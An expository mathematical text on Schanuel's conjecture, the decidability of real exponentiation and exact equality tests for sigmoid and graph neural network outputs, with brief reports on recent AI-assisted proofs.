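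In the running example, σ(2x − 1) − σ(x) is at least 0 exactly when 2x − 1 ≥ x, since σ is increasing. On the whole line, the accepted inputs therefore form the single interval x ≥ 1, and the only accepted input in the region from 0 to 1 is x = 1.

Van den Dries's results strengthen this. In an o-minimal structure, if a formula defines a set of real numbers for each choice of parameters, then a single bound on the number of intervals and points holds for all of these sets. The point p and the direction d are such parameters, so each network has one bound that holds for every line through its input space.

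These facts alone are not enough to decide a verification query. A network could accept only one short interval, or a single point, and testing inputs might never find it.

### Ressayre's axioms and the logarithm

In 1991 Jean-Pierre Ressayre found another proof that R_exp is model complete, and with it a set of axioms that describe the unrestricted exponential once everything about the restricted one is known. Van den Dries, Macintyre and Marker (1994), in *The Elementary Theory of Restricted Analytic Fields with Exponentiation*, developed his ideas for the larger structure R_an with e^x added. To the theory of R_an they add five kinds of axioms about e^x:

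- e^(x+y) = e^x·e^y;
- if x < y, then e^x < e^y;
- every positive number equals e^y for some y;
- for every positive integer n, if x > n² then e^x > xⁿ;
- for x between −1 and 1, e^x agrees with the restricted exponential.

They prove that these axioms determine the truth of every sentence in the language, and that adding a symbol for the logarithm restores quantifier elimination. Osgood's formula and the formula for ln x · ln(ln x) can then be rewritten without quantifiers. Every definable function can be defined piecewise by finitely many explicit expressions built from restricted analytic functions, exponentials and logarithms. They also give a new proof of o-minimality that uses neither Wilkie's theorem nor Khovanskii's.

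Their quantifier elimination does not give an algorithm for R_exp. The language has a symbol for every analytic function restricted to a box, and there are uncountably many of these, so a computer cannot represent them all by finite strings. Eliminating a quantifier from a formula that contains only e^x may introduce some of these other functions, and the final comparisons between numbers may then involve functions that no computer can calculate.

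### Why Wilkie's theorem is not an algorithm

The theorem is trivial for a sentence, which has no free variables. A true sentence is equivalent to 0 = 0 and a false one to 0 = 1, and both of these are existential formulas. Choosing between them requires already knowing whether the sentence is true. The theorem has content only for formulas with free variables, where a single existential formula must agree with the original formula for all values of the variables.

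Verification queries are already existential, so the conversion is unnecessary. Deciding them requires a way to determine whether a given equation between polynomials and exponentials has a real solution, and Wilkie's theorem does not provide one.

Wilkie's proof also does not show how to find the existential formula for a given φ. It proves that the formula exists by showing that otherwise two models A and B would violate the criterion about systems of equations. Tarski's question had motivated the work, but Wilkie deliberately left algorithms aside because, he writes, constant attention to them would have obscured the arguments. He refers the reader to a then-forthcoming paper with Angus Macintyre. In *Analytic continuation and Zilber's quasiminimality conjecture* (2023), Wilkie recalls that decidability was still his main concern in July 1993, about two years after the preprint.

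A suitable list of axioms would fill both gaps. Suppose a computer can list the axioms one by one, and every true sentence follows from them. The computer can then decide any sentence by going through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of the sentence or of its negation. It must eventually find one, because either the sentence or its negation is true. Conversely, if a theory is decidable, its true sentences can themselves serve as the axioms. So a complete theory is decidable exactly when it has a computable list of axioms. Tamara Servi, who looks for such axioms for R_exp in her thesis, notes that Tarski took this approach for the real field. The same search would also find the existential formula for any φ, since its equivalence to φ is one of the true sentences.

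Wilkie's proof gives no such list, because it uses the set of all true sentences of R_exp without identifying them. Ressayre's axioms don't give one either, since they rely on all true sentences about the restricted exponential. But they show why an algorithm for the restricted exponential would be enough to answer Tarski's question. The algorithm could list those sentences, which together with Ressayre's axioms would form a computable list for R_exp.

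Berarducci and Gallinaro have since closed part of the gap. They consider the axioms of ordered fields, the equations f(0) = 1 and f′ = f on the interval from −1 to 1, and the principle that every bounded, nonempty definable set has a least upper bound. A computer can list these axioms. They prove, without assuming any conjecture, that the axioms alone imply that every formula about the restricted exponential is equivalent to an existential one. A search through proofs will therefore find the existential formula. It may still fail to determine whether an existential sentence is true, because nobody has proved unconditionally that every sentence can be proved or disproved from the axioms. Berarducci and Gallinaro prove this for the restricted exponential, and for a similar list of axioms for R_exp, only by assuming Schanuel's conjecture.

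## What does Schanuel's conjecture say, and which parts are proved?

Schanuel's conjecture is, roughly, that complex numbers and their exponentials satisfy no algebraic equations except those that follow from the rule e^(x+y) = e^x·e^y. Stephen Schanuel proposed it in the 1960s, and Serge Lang published it in 1966. Mathematicians have proved several special cases, the oldest in 1873, but the full conjecture is open.

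### Transcendence degree

A number is algebraic if it is a root of some nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients, and transcendental otherwise. For example, √2 is algebraic because it is a root of x² − 2, and i is algebraic because it is a root of x² + 1. The number π is transcendental.

Numbers a₁, …, aₙ are algebraically independent if no nonzero polynomial P with rational coefficients satisfies P(a₁, …, aₙ) = 0. For a single number, this means that it is transcendental. Two transcendental numbers can be algebraically dependent, as π and π² + 1 are, because x = π and y = π² + 1 satisfy y − x² − 1 = 0.

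Linear independence over the rationals is a weaker condition. It rules out only equations of the form q₁a₁ + … + qₙaₙ = 0, where the qᵢ are rational and not all zero. The numbers 1 and √2 are linearly independent, although both are algebraic.

The transcendence degree of a list of numbers is the size of its largest algebraically independent subset. Algebraic numbers never add to the degree, so we can remove them before counting. For example, the list √2, π, π² + 1 has degree 1, because √2 is algebraic and the other two numbers are algebraically dependent.

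### The conjecture

Suppose z₁, …, zₙ are complex numbers that are linearly independent over the rationals. According to the conjecture, the 2n numbers

z₁, …, zₙ, e^(z₁), …, e^(zₙ)

then have transcendence degree at least n.

The condition on the zᵢ is necessary because a linear relation between exponents turns into a multiplicative relation between exponentials. For example, 1 and 2 are linearly dependent, and their list 1, 2, e, e² has degree only 1. The bound n is the best possible, since z = 1 gives the list 1, e, which has degree 1.

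For n = 1, linear independence only means that z is not zero. The conjecture is then that z and e^z are not both algebraic. For example, ln 2 must be transcendental because its exponential, 2, is algebraic. The n = 1 case was proved in 1882.

For n = 2, the conjecture is that if z₁ and z₂ are nonzero numbers whose ratio is not rational, then at least two of the four numbers z₁, z₂, e^(z₁) and e^(z₂) are algebraically independent. Nobody has proved this in general, or the conjecture for any larger n.

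### Consequences that nobody has proved

The case n = 2 would show that e and π are algebraically independent. Take z₁ = 1 and z₂ = iπ. They are linearly independent over the rationals, because if a + b·iπ = 0 with a and b rational, the real part gives a = 0 and the imaginary part gives b = 0. The list is

1, iπ, e, e^(iπ) = −1,

and the conjecture gives it a degree of at least 2. Since 1 and −1 are algebraic, iπ and e have to be algebraically independent. The factor i is algebraic as well, so removing it changes nothing, and e and π are algebraically independent too.

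Much less has been proved without the conjecture. The numbers e and π are the roots of x² − (e + π)x + eπ, so if e + π and eπ were both algebraic, e would be algebraic too. Since e is transcendental, at least one of e + π and eπ must be transcendental, but we can't tell from this argument which.

For e and ln 2, let z₁ = 1 and z₂ = ln 2. These are linearly independent over the rationals, because otherwise ln 2 would be a fraction p/q, so e^p would equal 2^q and e would be algebraic, which it is not. The conjecture then says that at least two of the numbers 1, ln 2, e and 2 are algebraically independent. Since 1 and 2 are algebraic, those two must be ln 2 and e, but their independence is also unproved. Both numbers can appear in a single verification query, since σ(1) involves e and σ(x) = 2/3 exactly when x = ln 2.

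The second derivation uses the conjecture only for real numbers, and Macintyre and Wilkie's theorem on the decidability of R_exp also needs only this case.

Kojelis and Lutz (2026), in *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and Their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture*, apply the conjecture to a question about what networks can distinguish. A graph neural network assigns a number to each vertex of a graph and updates it by adding up the neighbours' numbers and applying an activation function. If the possible numbers are linearly independent over the rationals, the sum reveals how often each one occurs among the neighbours. With e^x as the activation, m₁ neighbours of value a₁ and m₂ of value a₂ contribute

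e^(m₁a₁ + m₂a₂) = (e^(a₁))^(m₁)·(e^(a₂))^(m₂),

so different neighbourhoods give different products of powers. Schanuel's conjecture ensures that the new values are again linearly independent, and the argument can be repeated in the next layer. Assuming the conjecture, Kojelis and Lutz prove that networks with sigmoid or tanh activations and integer weights can tell apart all graphs that a standard test, the one-dimensional Weisfeiler–Leman test, tells apart in the same number of rounds. They also prove a partial converse. If a network with e^x as its activation achieves this on graphs with certain auxiliary vertices, then the conjecture holds for the numbers that arise in the network's computation.

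### Algebraic exponents

Charles Hermite proved in 1873 that e is transcendental, which is the case n = 1, z = 1. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann showed that e^z is transcendental for every nonzero algebraic z. This is the Hermite–Lindemann theorem, which covers the whole case n = 1. It implies that π is transcendental, because e^(iπ) = −1 is algebraic and so iπ cannot be. *IsTranscendentalPi* contains a version of that proof in Lean, a programming language for writing computer-checked proofs.

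The Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, which Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885, covers every n but requires all the exponents to be algebraic. If z₁, …, zₙ are algebraic and linearly independent over the rationals, then e^(z₁), …, e^(zₙ) are algebraically independent. For example, e and e^√2 are algebraically independent. Kojelis and Lutz explain that this is a special case of the conjecture because algebraic exponents add nothing to the transcendence degree, so the exponentials must account for all n.

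### Logarithms

When the exponentials are algebraic instead, the exponents are logarithms of algebraic numbers, and the known theorems are weaker than the conjecture. Aleksander Gelfond and Theodor Schneider proved independently in 1934 that a^b is transcendental if a and b are algebraic, a is neither 0 nor 1, and b is irrational. For example, 2^√2 is transcendental.

Schanuel's conjecture implies that ln 2 and 2^√2 are algebraically independent. With z₁ = ln 2 and z₂ = √2·ln 2, the numbers ln 2, √2·ln 2, 2 and 2^√2 must have transcendence degree at least 2. The first two differ only by an algebraic factor, so together they contribute at most 1, and the number 2 contributes nothing. The remaining degree must come from 2^√2. The Gelfond–Schneider theorem proves only that 2^√2 is transcendental.

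Alan Baker proved in 1966 that if logarithms of algebraic numbers are linearly independent over the rationals, then these logarithms and the number 1 are linearly independent over the algebraic numbers. His theorem rules out equations such as α·ln 2 + β·ln 3 = γ with algebraic α, β and γ that are not all zero, but not equations that contain the product ln 2·ln 3 or higher powers of the logarithms. Schanuel's conjecture would rule those out too, so it also implies Baker's theorem.

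*Joint distribution of leftmost digits in positional notation and Schanuel's conjecture* (2026) uses the conjecture to show that the natural logarithms of the primes are algebraically independent, which is stronger than linear independence. The logarithms are linearly independent over the rationals because a nontrivial linear relation between them with integer coefficients would make a product of prime powers equal to 1, contradicting unique factorization. Their exponentials are the primes, which are algebraic, so Schanuel's conjecture implies that the logarithms are algebraically independent. Without Schanuel's conjecture, this algebraic independence remains unproved.

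### Nesterenko and Ax

Yuri Nesterenko proved in 1996 that π and e^π are algebraically independent. This is the case z₁ = π, z₂ = iπ of Schanuel's conjecture, for which the list is π, iπ, e^π, −1. Nesterenko's theorem also shows that π, e^π and Γ(1/4) are algebraically independent, where Γ(1/4) is a value of the gamma function about which the conjecture implies nothing. His proof relies on modular functions, whose values at e^(−2π) involve π. Number theorists know of no similar functions that connect e with π.

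In 1971 James Ax proved an analogue for functions, which Schanuel had also conjectured. Let f₁, …, fₙ be power series in t that have no constant term and are linearly independent over the rationals. Then these series and their exponentials have transcendence degree at least n, even if the polynomials in the definition may have rational functions of t as coefficients. For the single series t, this means that e^t satisfies no nontrivial polynomial equation with such coefficients.

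Functions are easier to handle than numbers because differentiating an equation between functions gives further equations. Ax's theorem leaves open what happens at individual points. For example, e^t − 2 is not the zero function, but it is zero at t = ln 2.

### Why number theorists believe it but cannot prove it

Most number theorists expect the conjecture to be true. Every theorem above about exponentials of numbers agrees with it, and Ax's theorem proves the corresponding statement for functions. Cristiana Bertolin showed in 2002 that it would also follow from a generalized form of Grothendieck's period conjecture, a broad prediction about numbers that arise as integrals in algebraic geometry. If z₁ and z₂ are chosen at random, the four numbers in the list have degree 4 with probability 1, since each polynomial equation holds only on a set of pairs with probability 0 and there are only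 countably many such equations. This evidence is circumstantial, because e, π and ln 2 are not random and the proved cases all have some special structure that a general pair lacks.

*An introduction to the strategy of transcendence proofs* (2026) sets out the scheme that the classical proofs share. In its simplest form, one assumes that the exponentials in question are rational and builds a determinant from them. Analysis shows that this determinant is so small that clearing denominators gives an integer smaller than 1 in absolute value, which must be zero. A separate argument shows that it is not zero, a contradiction. Gelfond's and Schneider's proofs both follow this scheme and involve the same numbers.

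Given ℓ numbers xᵢ and d numbers yⱼ, each set linearly independent over the rationals, the scheme proves that at least one of the exponentials e^(xᵢyⱼ) is transcendental when ℓd is greater than ℓ + d. The case ℓ = 2 and d = 3 is the six exponentials theorem. It implies that if 2^t, 3^t and 5^t are all integers for some real t, then t is an integer. Drawing the same conclusion from 2^t and 3^t alone would require the case ℓ = d = 2, where ℓd and ℓ + d both equal 4 and the method, as the same introduction puts it, "just misses". That case is the four exponentials conjecture, another unproved consequence of Schanuel's conjecture.

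An equation between e and π causes a more basic difficulty. If one assumes P(e, π) = 0, the calculation still contains a transcendental number, so clearing denominators produces expressions like 355 − 113π, which is about 0.00003, instead of an integer. Such expressions can be arbitrarily close to zero without being zero. In 1949, Gelfond overcame this difficulty for some numbers and proved that 2^(∛2) and 2^(∛4) are algebraically independent, but his method does not work for e and π.

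Logic alone cannot prove Schanuel's conjecture either. In 2004 Boris Zilber constructed fields with an exponential function for which the conjecture holds by design. He conjectured that one of them is the field of complex numbers with the usual e^z. The same construction can also produce fields in which Schanuel's conjecture fails, so a proof has to use some property of e^z that those fields lack.

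### Results and claims from 2025 and 2026

*Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*, from November 2026, still calls Schanuel's conjecture "widely open" for the complex numbers. The paper's main theorem assumes the conjecture, and an appendix proves some of the results without it for exponential polynomials that are generic in a suitable sense. Self-published claimed proofs of the full conjecture circulate online, but number theorists have accepted none of them.

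Recent partial results mostly extend the classical theorems. *Algebraic independence of the exponential and Weierstrass ℘-functions* (2026) proves that exponentials and values of ℘, a function with two independent periods, are algebraically independent together. All the arguments must still be algebraic, as in the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, and ℘ must have an extra symmetry called complex multiplication. *The Siegel-Shidlovskii Method Revisited* (2026) bounds how close to zero a polynomial in values of E-functions can be, but only when those values are already known to be algebraically independent.

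*Linear forms in logarithms of rational numbers* (2026) presents a bound, with the best possible exponent, on how close linear combinations of logarithms of rational numbers can come to zero. Baker's method gives weaker bounds that a computer can calculate. The new bound is ineffective because the proof limits how the exceptions can accumulate but not the size of their denominators, so an algorithm could not use it to decide when it has computed enough digits.

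*UQ* (2025), a benchmark of unsolved questions, includes a language model's answer to a question about a chain of growing sets of numbers. The answer assumes Schanuel's conjecture. The verdict on it was "Correct (Borderline)", and the person who posed the question commented that the conjecture would settle only part of it.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Chip.pl's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia* (2026) lists among their topics the irrationality exponent of π, which measures how closely fractions can approximate π. Schanuel's conjecture concerns polynomial equations, not the quality of approximations, so this topic is not a case of it. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original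 problems, and within days of the release three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs.

A machine might find a proof by a route number theorists do not foresee. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on 20 November 2026 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Several groups compiled the proof's roughly 17 million lines of Lean the same day. Checks for redefined symbols were still running, and nobody yet understood the argument's many steps.

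## Can a computer tell whether a sigmoid network's output equals a threshold exactly?

The simplest verification query compares a network's output at a single input with a threshold. When the input, weights and biases are rational, an algorithm can always make this comparison exactly for a network with one layer of sigmoid neurons. For two or more layers, there is a procedure whose answers are always correct, but it is guaranteed to give an answer only if Schanuel's conjecture is true.

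Wurm warned that comparing two outputs of a classifier might be impossible. This is the same problem as comparing one output with a threshold, since one can subtract the two outputs and compare the result with 0. So even if we know that a classifier assigns the same class to all images close to a given image, we may not be able to tell which class it is by running the classifier on that image.

### What more digits can prove

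A computer can calculate σ(x) to as many digits as we like, with a guaranteed bound on the error. For example, a single neuron with pre-activation 10^(−6) has an output about 2 × 10^(−20) below the threshold 0.50000025. Standard double-precision arithmetic cannot detect this gap because it carries only about 16 digits, but a calculation with 25 digits proves that the output is below the threshold.

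Computing more digits eventually reveals any difference between a network's output and a threshold, but it cannot confirm that the two are equal. For example, σ(3) + σ(−3) is exactly 1, so every calculation returns an interval that contains 1. The intervals shrink as precision increases, but each still leaves room for a smaller difference. A program that adds digits until it finds a difference will therefore run forever when the numbers are equal.

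No algorithm can test equality for all the real numbers that programs can compute. Boehm (2020), in *Towards an API for the Real Numbers*, gives a short proof. For any program, take the number between 0 and 1 whose ith binary digit is 0 if the program halts within i steps and 1 if it does not. Each digit is easy to compute, and the number equals 1 exactly when the program never halts. A test for equality with 1 would therefore solve the halting problem, which is undecidable. Boehm notes that nobody can enter such a number on a calculator. A sigmoid network's output, by contrast, comes from an explicit formula with exponentials, which an equality test can use.

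### One sigmoid layer

Let D be a common denominator of the pre-activations, and let t = e^(1/D). For example, if the pre-activations are 1/2 and 2/3, then D = 6 and the neurons have the values t³/(1 + t³) and t⁴/(1 + t⁴). In general, a pre-activation k/D gives t^k/(1 + t^k), so the network's output is a quotient of two polynomials in t with rational coefficients. Subtracting the threshold and multiplying by the quotient's denominator reduces the problem to checking whether P(t) = 0 for a known polynomial P.

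The number t is transcendental, because otherwise its Dth power, e, would be algebraic. So P(t) is zero only if every coefficient of P is zero, which a computer can check. If some coefficient is not zero, the output differs from the threshold, and the computer can find which is larger by calculating both to enough digits.

For σ(3) + σ(−3) and the threshold 1, we have D = 1 and t = e. The two neurons have the values t³/(t³ + 1) and 1/(t³ + 1). Subtracting 1 from their sum gives the numerator

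t³ + 1 − (t³ + 1) = 0,

which proves the equality. For σ(3) + σ(−2), the same calculation gives the numerator t³ − t². This is not the zero polynomial, so the sum is not 1. (It is about 1.07.)

Multiplying out the denominators of n neurons can produce 2ⁿ terms. We can avoid this by using σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z) and σ(0) = ½ to rewrite the output with only positive pre-activations, then combining neurons that have the same pre-activation. The output of a network with one sigmoid layer is rational exactly when the coefficients of the remaining neurons are all zero, so it can equal a rational threshold only in that case. This is because, if we treat t as a complex variable, the term t^k/(1 + t^k) becomes infinite at t = e^(iπ/k), while terms with smaller exponents stay finite there and so cannot cancel the term with the largest exponent.

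ReLU layers before the sigmoid layer don't affect the method, because they turn rational numbers into rational numbers. The method also works for a ReLU network that ends in softmax, because the output probabilities are again quotients of polynomials in t. If the input contains irrational algebraic numbers such as √2, the method uses the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem instead of the transcendence of e.

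### Two sigmoid layers

Now feed the value of one sigmoid neuron into another, and ask whether

σ(a·σ(1) + b) = r

for given rational numbers a, b and r, with r between 0 and 1. The sigmoid takes the value r only at ln(r/(1 − r)). With q = r/(1 − r), the question is therefore whether

a·e/(1 + e) + b = ln q.

For the common threshold r = ½, the right-hand side is 0 and the problem reduces to the case of a single sigmoid layer, so the equation holds only if a and b are both 0. For r = 2/3, the right-hand side is ln 2, and no known theorem settles the question in general. The Hermite–Lindemann theorem shows that ln 2 is transcendental, but the left-hand side is also transcendental unless a = 0, so this does not rule out equality. Baker's theorem does not apply because it covers logarithms with algebraic coefficients, and e is not algebraic.

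We can choose a and b to make the two sides as close as we like. With a = 1 and b = −0.03791139807, the output exceeds 2/3 by about 10^(−14). Using more digits in b would make the gap smaller.

Schanuel's conjecture implies that the two sides are never equal when q is not 1. By the same argument as for e and ln 2, it makes e and ln q algebraically independent, but equality would give a polynomial relation between them. This suggests an algorithm for r ≠ ½ that calculates more and more digits of the output and the threshold until they differ. Any answer it gives is correct even if the conjecture is false, but in that case it might run forever. *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture*, by Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues, describes many algorithms from logic and computer algebra that likewise use the conjecture to rule out equality and approximation for the rest.

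### Richardson's zero test

Calculating digits is not enough for all networks with two layers, because some of their outputs do equal the threshold. Suppose the first layer computes σ(1) and σ(−1). In the second layer, one neuron adds these values, and another ignores them and has bias 1. The output is the difference

σ(σ(1) + σ(−1)) − σ(1).

This is exactly 0, because σ(1) + σ(−1) = 1. An algorithm has to discover that fact.

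Daniel Richardson developed a test for whether an expression equals 0. It runs two procedures side by side. One calculates the expression to more and more digits and stops if the error interval no longer contains 0. The other searches for an algebraic proof that the expression is 0. Karimov and colleagues explain the test for expressions that may contain roots and logarithms as well as exponentials, but sigmoid networks need only exponentials.

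1. List the exponents α₁, …, α_k that occur in the expression, with inner ones before outer ones, and replace each e^(αᵢ) by a variable xᵢ. The expression becomes an algebraic formula in these variables.
2. Simplify the formula. If it is zero for all values of the variables, the expression is 0.
3. Otherwise, look for integers c₁, …, c_j, with c_j not zero, such that c₁α₁ + … + c_jα_j = 0. Accept a relation only if it has a proof of the same algebraic kind. Then use it to express x_j by the earlier variables, and return to step 2 with one exponential fewer.

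In the example, the exponents are 1, −1 and σ(1) + σ(−1). The first two add up to 0, so x₂ = 1/x₁. The third exponent is then x₁/(x₁ + 1) + 1/(x₁ + 1) = 1, which equals the first exponent. So x₃ = x₁, and the whole expression becomes x₁/(x₁ + 1) − x₁/(x₁ + 1) = 0.

Step 3 can remove only finitely many exponentials. When no relations remain, the k remaining exponents are linearly independent over the rationals, so Schanuel's conjecture implies that the exponents and their exponentials together have transcendence degree at least k. Each exponent is an algebraic formula in the exponentials inside it, so it adds nothing to the degree, and the k exponentials must be algebraically independent. If the formula is not identically zero, its value is therefore nonzero and the numerical search will halt. The same reasoning, applied to the inner exponentials, shows that every relation needed in step 3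 has an algebraic proof.

Only this proof that the test halts depends on the conjecture. The test's answers do not, because it reports equality only after finding an algebraic identity, and a difference only after finding an interval that does not contain 0. *What is a closed-form number?* adds, from a personal communication with Richardson, that if Schanuel's conjecture is false, some counterexample consists of numbers that the test covers. *The Threshold Problem for Hypergeometric Sequences with Quadratic Parameters* (2022) quotes Richardson's remark that a failure to terminate would be "even more interesting" than success. Nobody could observe such a failure directly, though, because a run that will never end looks the same as one that has not finished yet.

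In 1997 Richardson extended the test to numbers that have no explicit formula. *How to recognize zero?* considers points that are isolated, nonsingular solutions of n equations in n unknowns, where each equation is either a polynomial equation with rational coefficients or has the form x_j = e^(xᵢ). Polynomials in the coordinates of such a point are called elementary numbers. As *Nonnegativity Problems for Matrix Semigroups* (2023) describes them, they are the numbers one gets from the rationals by explicit or implicit use of arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms. A network's output at a rational input is elementary, because the equations for its neurons have this form. So is the solution of x·e^x = 1. Implicit numbers become important when a query does not fix the input, since the input that gives the largest output may be known only as the solution of some equations. (Richardson's negative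 theorem of 1968, which MathWorld states, is about functions of a variable rather than constants.)

### Zero tests in software

*What is a closed-form number?* describes the problem as more or less solved in practice, but programmers who needed such a test have been less optimistic. In 2020, Boehm knew of no implementation of Richardson's procedure, and Johansson (2020) wrote in *Calcium* that apparently nobody had ever implemented it fully.

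Calcium is a C library for exact calculation with real and complex numbers. Its zero test resembles Richardson's but may end without an answer. In each round, it simplifies the expression using the algebraic relations found so far, evaluates it numerically, and searches for new relations. The search uses the LLL algorithm to find candidate integer relations that fit the calculated digits, and Calcium uses a candidate only after proving it exactly. If the test is still undecided, Calcium increases the precision, for example from 64 bits up to 4,096, and returns "unknown" if it reaches the limit without a proof either way. Exact proofs are necessary because the digits can suggest a relation that is false. For instance, e^(π√163) is within 10^(−12) of an integer but is not an integer.

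Johansson tested Calcium by applying a discrete Fourier transform to a list of numbers, reversing it and checking that the result exactly equals the original list. For the fractions 1/(1 + nπ), which resemble sigmoid outputs in form, this took 0.12 seconds for 20 numbers and 216 seconds for 100. Many neural networks have more than 100 neurons in a single layer.

Boehm took a simpler approach for Google's Android calculator. The program stores each number as a rational factor times a real number that it can calculate to any precision. Where possible, it also attaches a label such as "e^x for this rational x". Its isComparable function uses the labels and theorems such as Lindemann–Weierstrass to check whether an exact comparison is certain to halt. The calculator displays ln(e²) as exactly 2, but it does not identify π² − π² as 0, because no label describes π². No label describes σ(3) = e³/(1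 + e³) either, so the same rules would not identify σ(3) + σ(−3) as exactly 1.

Proving that two numbers differ can also be impractical. Boehm's example is 1 − e^(−e^1000), which agrees with 1 for more than 10^433 decimal places. A sigmoid neuron with pre-activation 10^100 causes the same difficulty because its output is only about e^(−10^100) below 1. Johansson notes that asymptotic expansions can handle such cases without calculating the digits, but Calcium did not use them.

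Some researchers hoped that a modest number of digits would always be enough if no exponent exceeds 1 in absolute value. In the strongest version of this conjecture, the number of digits needed grows only in proportion to the length of the expression. A paper by van der Hoeven (2006) gives a counterexample to that version, and also refutes every bound that grows like a fixed power of the length if the expressions may contain algebraic numbers. The expressions in the paper can include logarithms, which sigmoid networks don't use, so a bound of this kind might still hold for those networks.

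### Graph networks

For certain graph neural networks, Schanuel's conjecture would make it possible to test equality without calculating any digits. In the networks that Kojelis and Lutz study, each layer replaces the number x_v of a vertex v by

σ(c·x_v + a·(sum of the neighbours' numbers) + b).

The Weisfeiler–Leman test works in a similar way but uses colours. In each round, two vertices receive the same new colour exactly when they had the same old colour and the same number of neighbours of each colour. If the test cannot separate two vertices in L rounds, an L-layer network must give them equal numbers. Assuming Schanuel's conjecture, Kojelis and Lutz proved the converse for suitable rational weights, so that vertices with equal outputs must also have the same colour. For these weights, one can therefore check whether two outputs are exactly equal by comparing the vertices' colours.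 This comparison always halts, but it could give the wrong answer if the conjecture is false, because two vertices with different colours could then have equal outputs.

The weights c = 1, a = 2 and b = 0 are enough in every layer, for graphs of any size, because a vertex's own value counts once and each neighbour's counts twice. With c = a = 1, a vertex with value u and one neighbour of value v would get the same sum as a vertex with value v and one neighbour of value u. Similar collisions occur whenever c/a is a positive whole number. Earlier work showed that almost all real weights succeed, but left open whether any rational ones do. For ReLU and other activations made of polynomial pieces, no network with a fixed number of layers can match even two rounds of the test on all graphs.

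Kojelis and Lutz also ran such networks on 500 random graphs with 20 to 100 vertices. With many choices of weights, the sigmoid and tanh networks separated the same vertices as the test on every graph. The networks failed where c/a was a whole number, as the theory predicts, and did worse with large weights, probably because their values were too close to 1 to tell apart in floating-point arithmetic. These runs compared rounded numbers, so they are not evidence for the conjecture.

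Kojelis and Lutz prove their partial converse, for networks with e^x as the activation, by turning an algebraic relation into a pair of graphs. Each auxiliary vertex in these graphs is updated without using its own value, so its new value is a constant times the product of one factor for each neighbour. Suppose three of these factors satisfied z₁z₂ = z₃². An auxiliary vertex attached to vertices with the factors z₁ and z₂ would then have the same value as one attached to two vertices with the factor z₃, although the Weisfeiler–Leman test distinguishes them. For a general polynomial relation, Kojelis and Lutz move the negative terms to the other side and build one graph for each side. A network that matches the test therefore cannot have any such relation among its factors. The proof also works for the hyperbolic sine and cosine, but whether it extends to the sigmoid is open.

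## How does Schanuel's conjecture give a decision procedure, and at what cost?

Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that the theory of R_exp is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true for real numbers. *On the Decidability of Monadic Theories of Arithmetic Predicates* (2024) explains that the conjecture is needed only to guarantee that the algorithm in their proof halts, so every answer the algorithm gives is correct even if the conjecture is false. An exact verifier for sigmoid networks could in principle use the algorithm today, but nobody can guarantee that it would always finish, and the proof gives no bound on its running time.

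The core of the algorithm is a search for evidence that an equation has a real solution. The search can confirm that a solution exists, but it runs forever if there is none. Macintyre and Wilkie therefore needed a way to express the absence of a solution as a "yes" answer to some other question.

### Turning "no" into "yes"

A sigmoid network with bounded inputs is unsafe exactly when the existential sentence "some allowed input gives a forbidden output" is true. The negation of this sentence is a claim about all inputs, but Macintyre and Wilkie found an algorithm that converts every formula about the restricted exponential into an equivalent existential formula. The converted negation is true exactly when the network is safe. The verifier can therefore search in parallel for a solution to the original sentence and a solution to the converted negation. One of the two sentences is true, so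 the verifier always halts if the search finds a solution whenever one exists.

The conversion itself does not depend on any conjecture. It is a search through proofs, so it needs a computable list of axioms strong enough to prove every formula equivalent to some existential one. Servi (2006), in *On the First Order Theory of Real Exponentiation*, explains what Macintyre and Wilkie put on the list. It includes the axioms of ordered fields, the differential equation of the exponential function, the least upper bound principle for definable sets, and Khovanskii's bounds on how many isolated solutions a system of exponential equations can have. The most technical axioms concern the function

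e(x) = e^(1/(1+x²)).

Like the restricted exponential, e(x) uses only a bounded piece of the exponential, but it is smooth on the whole real line, while the restricted exponential jumps to 0 at the ends of an interval. Each function can be defined from the other. For example, if 0 < u ≤ 1, then e^u equals e(x) for any x with (1 + x²)·u = 1.

The axioms about e(x) express the growth law that Wilkie uses to prove model completeness, which says that functions grow like x^q for some rational q. A single first-order sentence can limit q to a finite list of values, such as 1/2, 1 and 3/2, but can't say that q is rational. Macintyre and Wilkie therefore needed an algorithm that calculates a finite list of possible exponents from the number of variables and the degree of the equations.

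They obtained the list by counting complex solutions. On the curve y² = x³, for example, y grows like x^(3/2). The exponent's denominator is 2 because a typical x has two complex values of y, and its numerator is 3 because a typical y has three complex values of x. In general, the number of solutions bounds both the numerator and the denominator, and Khovanskii's theorem gives a computable bound on that number.

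Later work shortened the list of axioms. Servi showed that the implicit function theorem and a version of Newton's method, which Macintyre and Wilkie had included as axioms, follow from the rest. Berarducci and Gallinaro's list omits Khovanskii's bounds and the growth axioms. They could not derive the growth law from their axioms without Schanuel's conjecture, so they replaced that part of Wilkie's proof with an argument based on Ax's theorem about functions. If the conjecture is true, searching through proofs from their similar list for R_exp would decide every sentence without any search for solutions.

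Servi knew of no such conversion algorithm for the full exponential function in 2006. Macintyre and Wilkie therefore work with the restricted exponential, since a decision algorithm for its theory also yields one for R_exp.

### Proving that a solution exists

An existential sentence reduces to one equation g(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0, where g is a polynomial in the variables and their exponentials. The existence of a solution is easiest to prove for a system F of n equations in n unknowns with a nonsingular solution, meaning one where the determinant of the partial derivatives of F is not zero. A computer can prove that such a solution exists by calculating with rational numbers near it.

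Servi uses a version of Newton's method for this. Choose a rational point x₀ and three numbers a₀, a₁ and a₂, each at least 1. The test has two conditions:

- |F(x₀)| < 1/(4n³a₀³a₁a₂);
- at every point within distance 1/(2n³a₀²a₁a₂) of x₀, the matrix of first derivatives has size less than a₁, its inverse has size less than a₀, and the second derivatives have size less than a₂.

If both conditions hold, F has a nonsingular solution within that distance of x₀.

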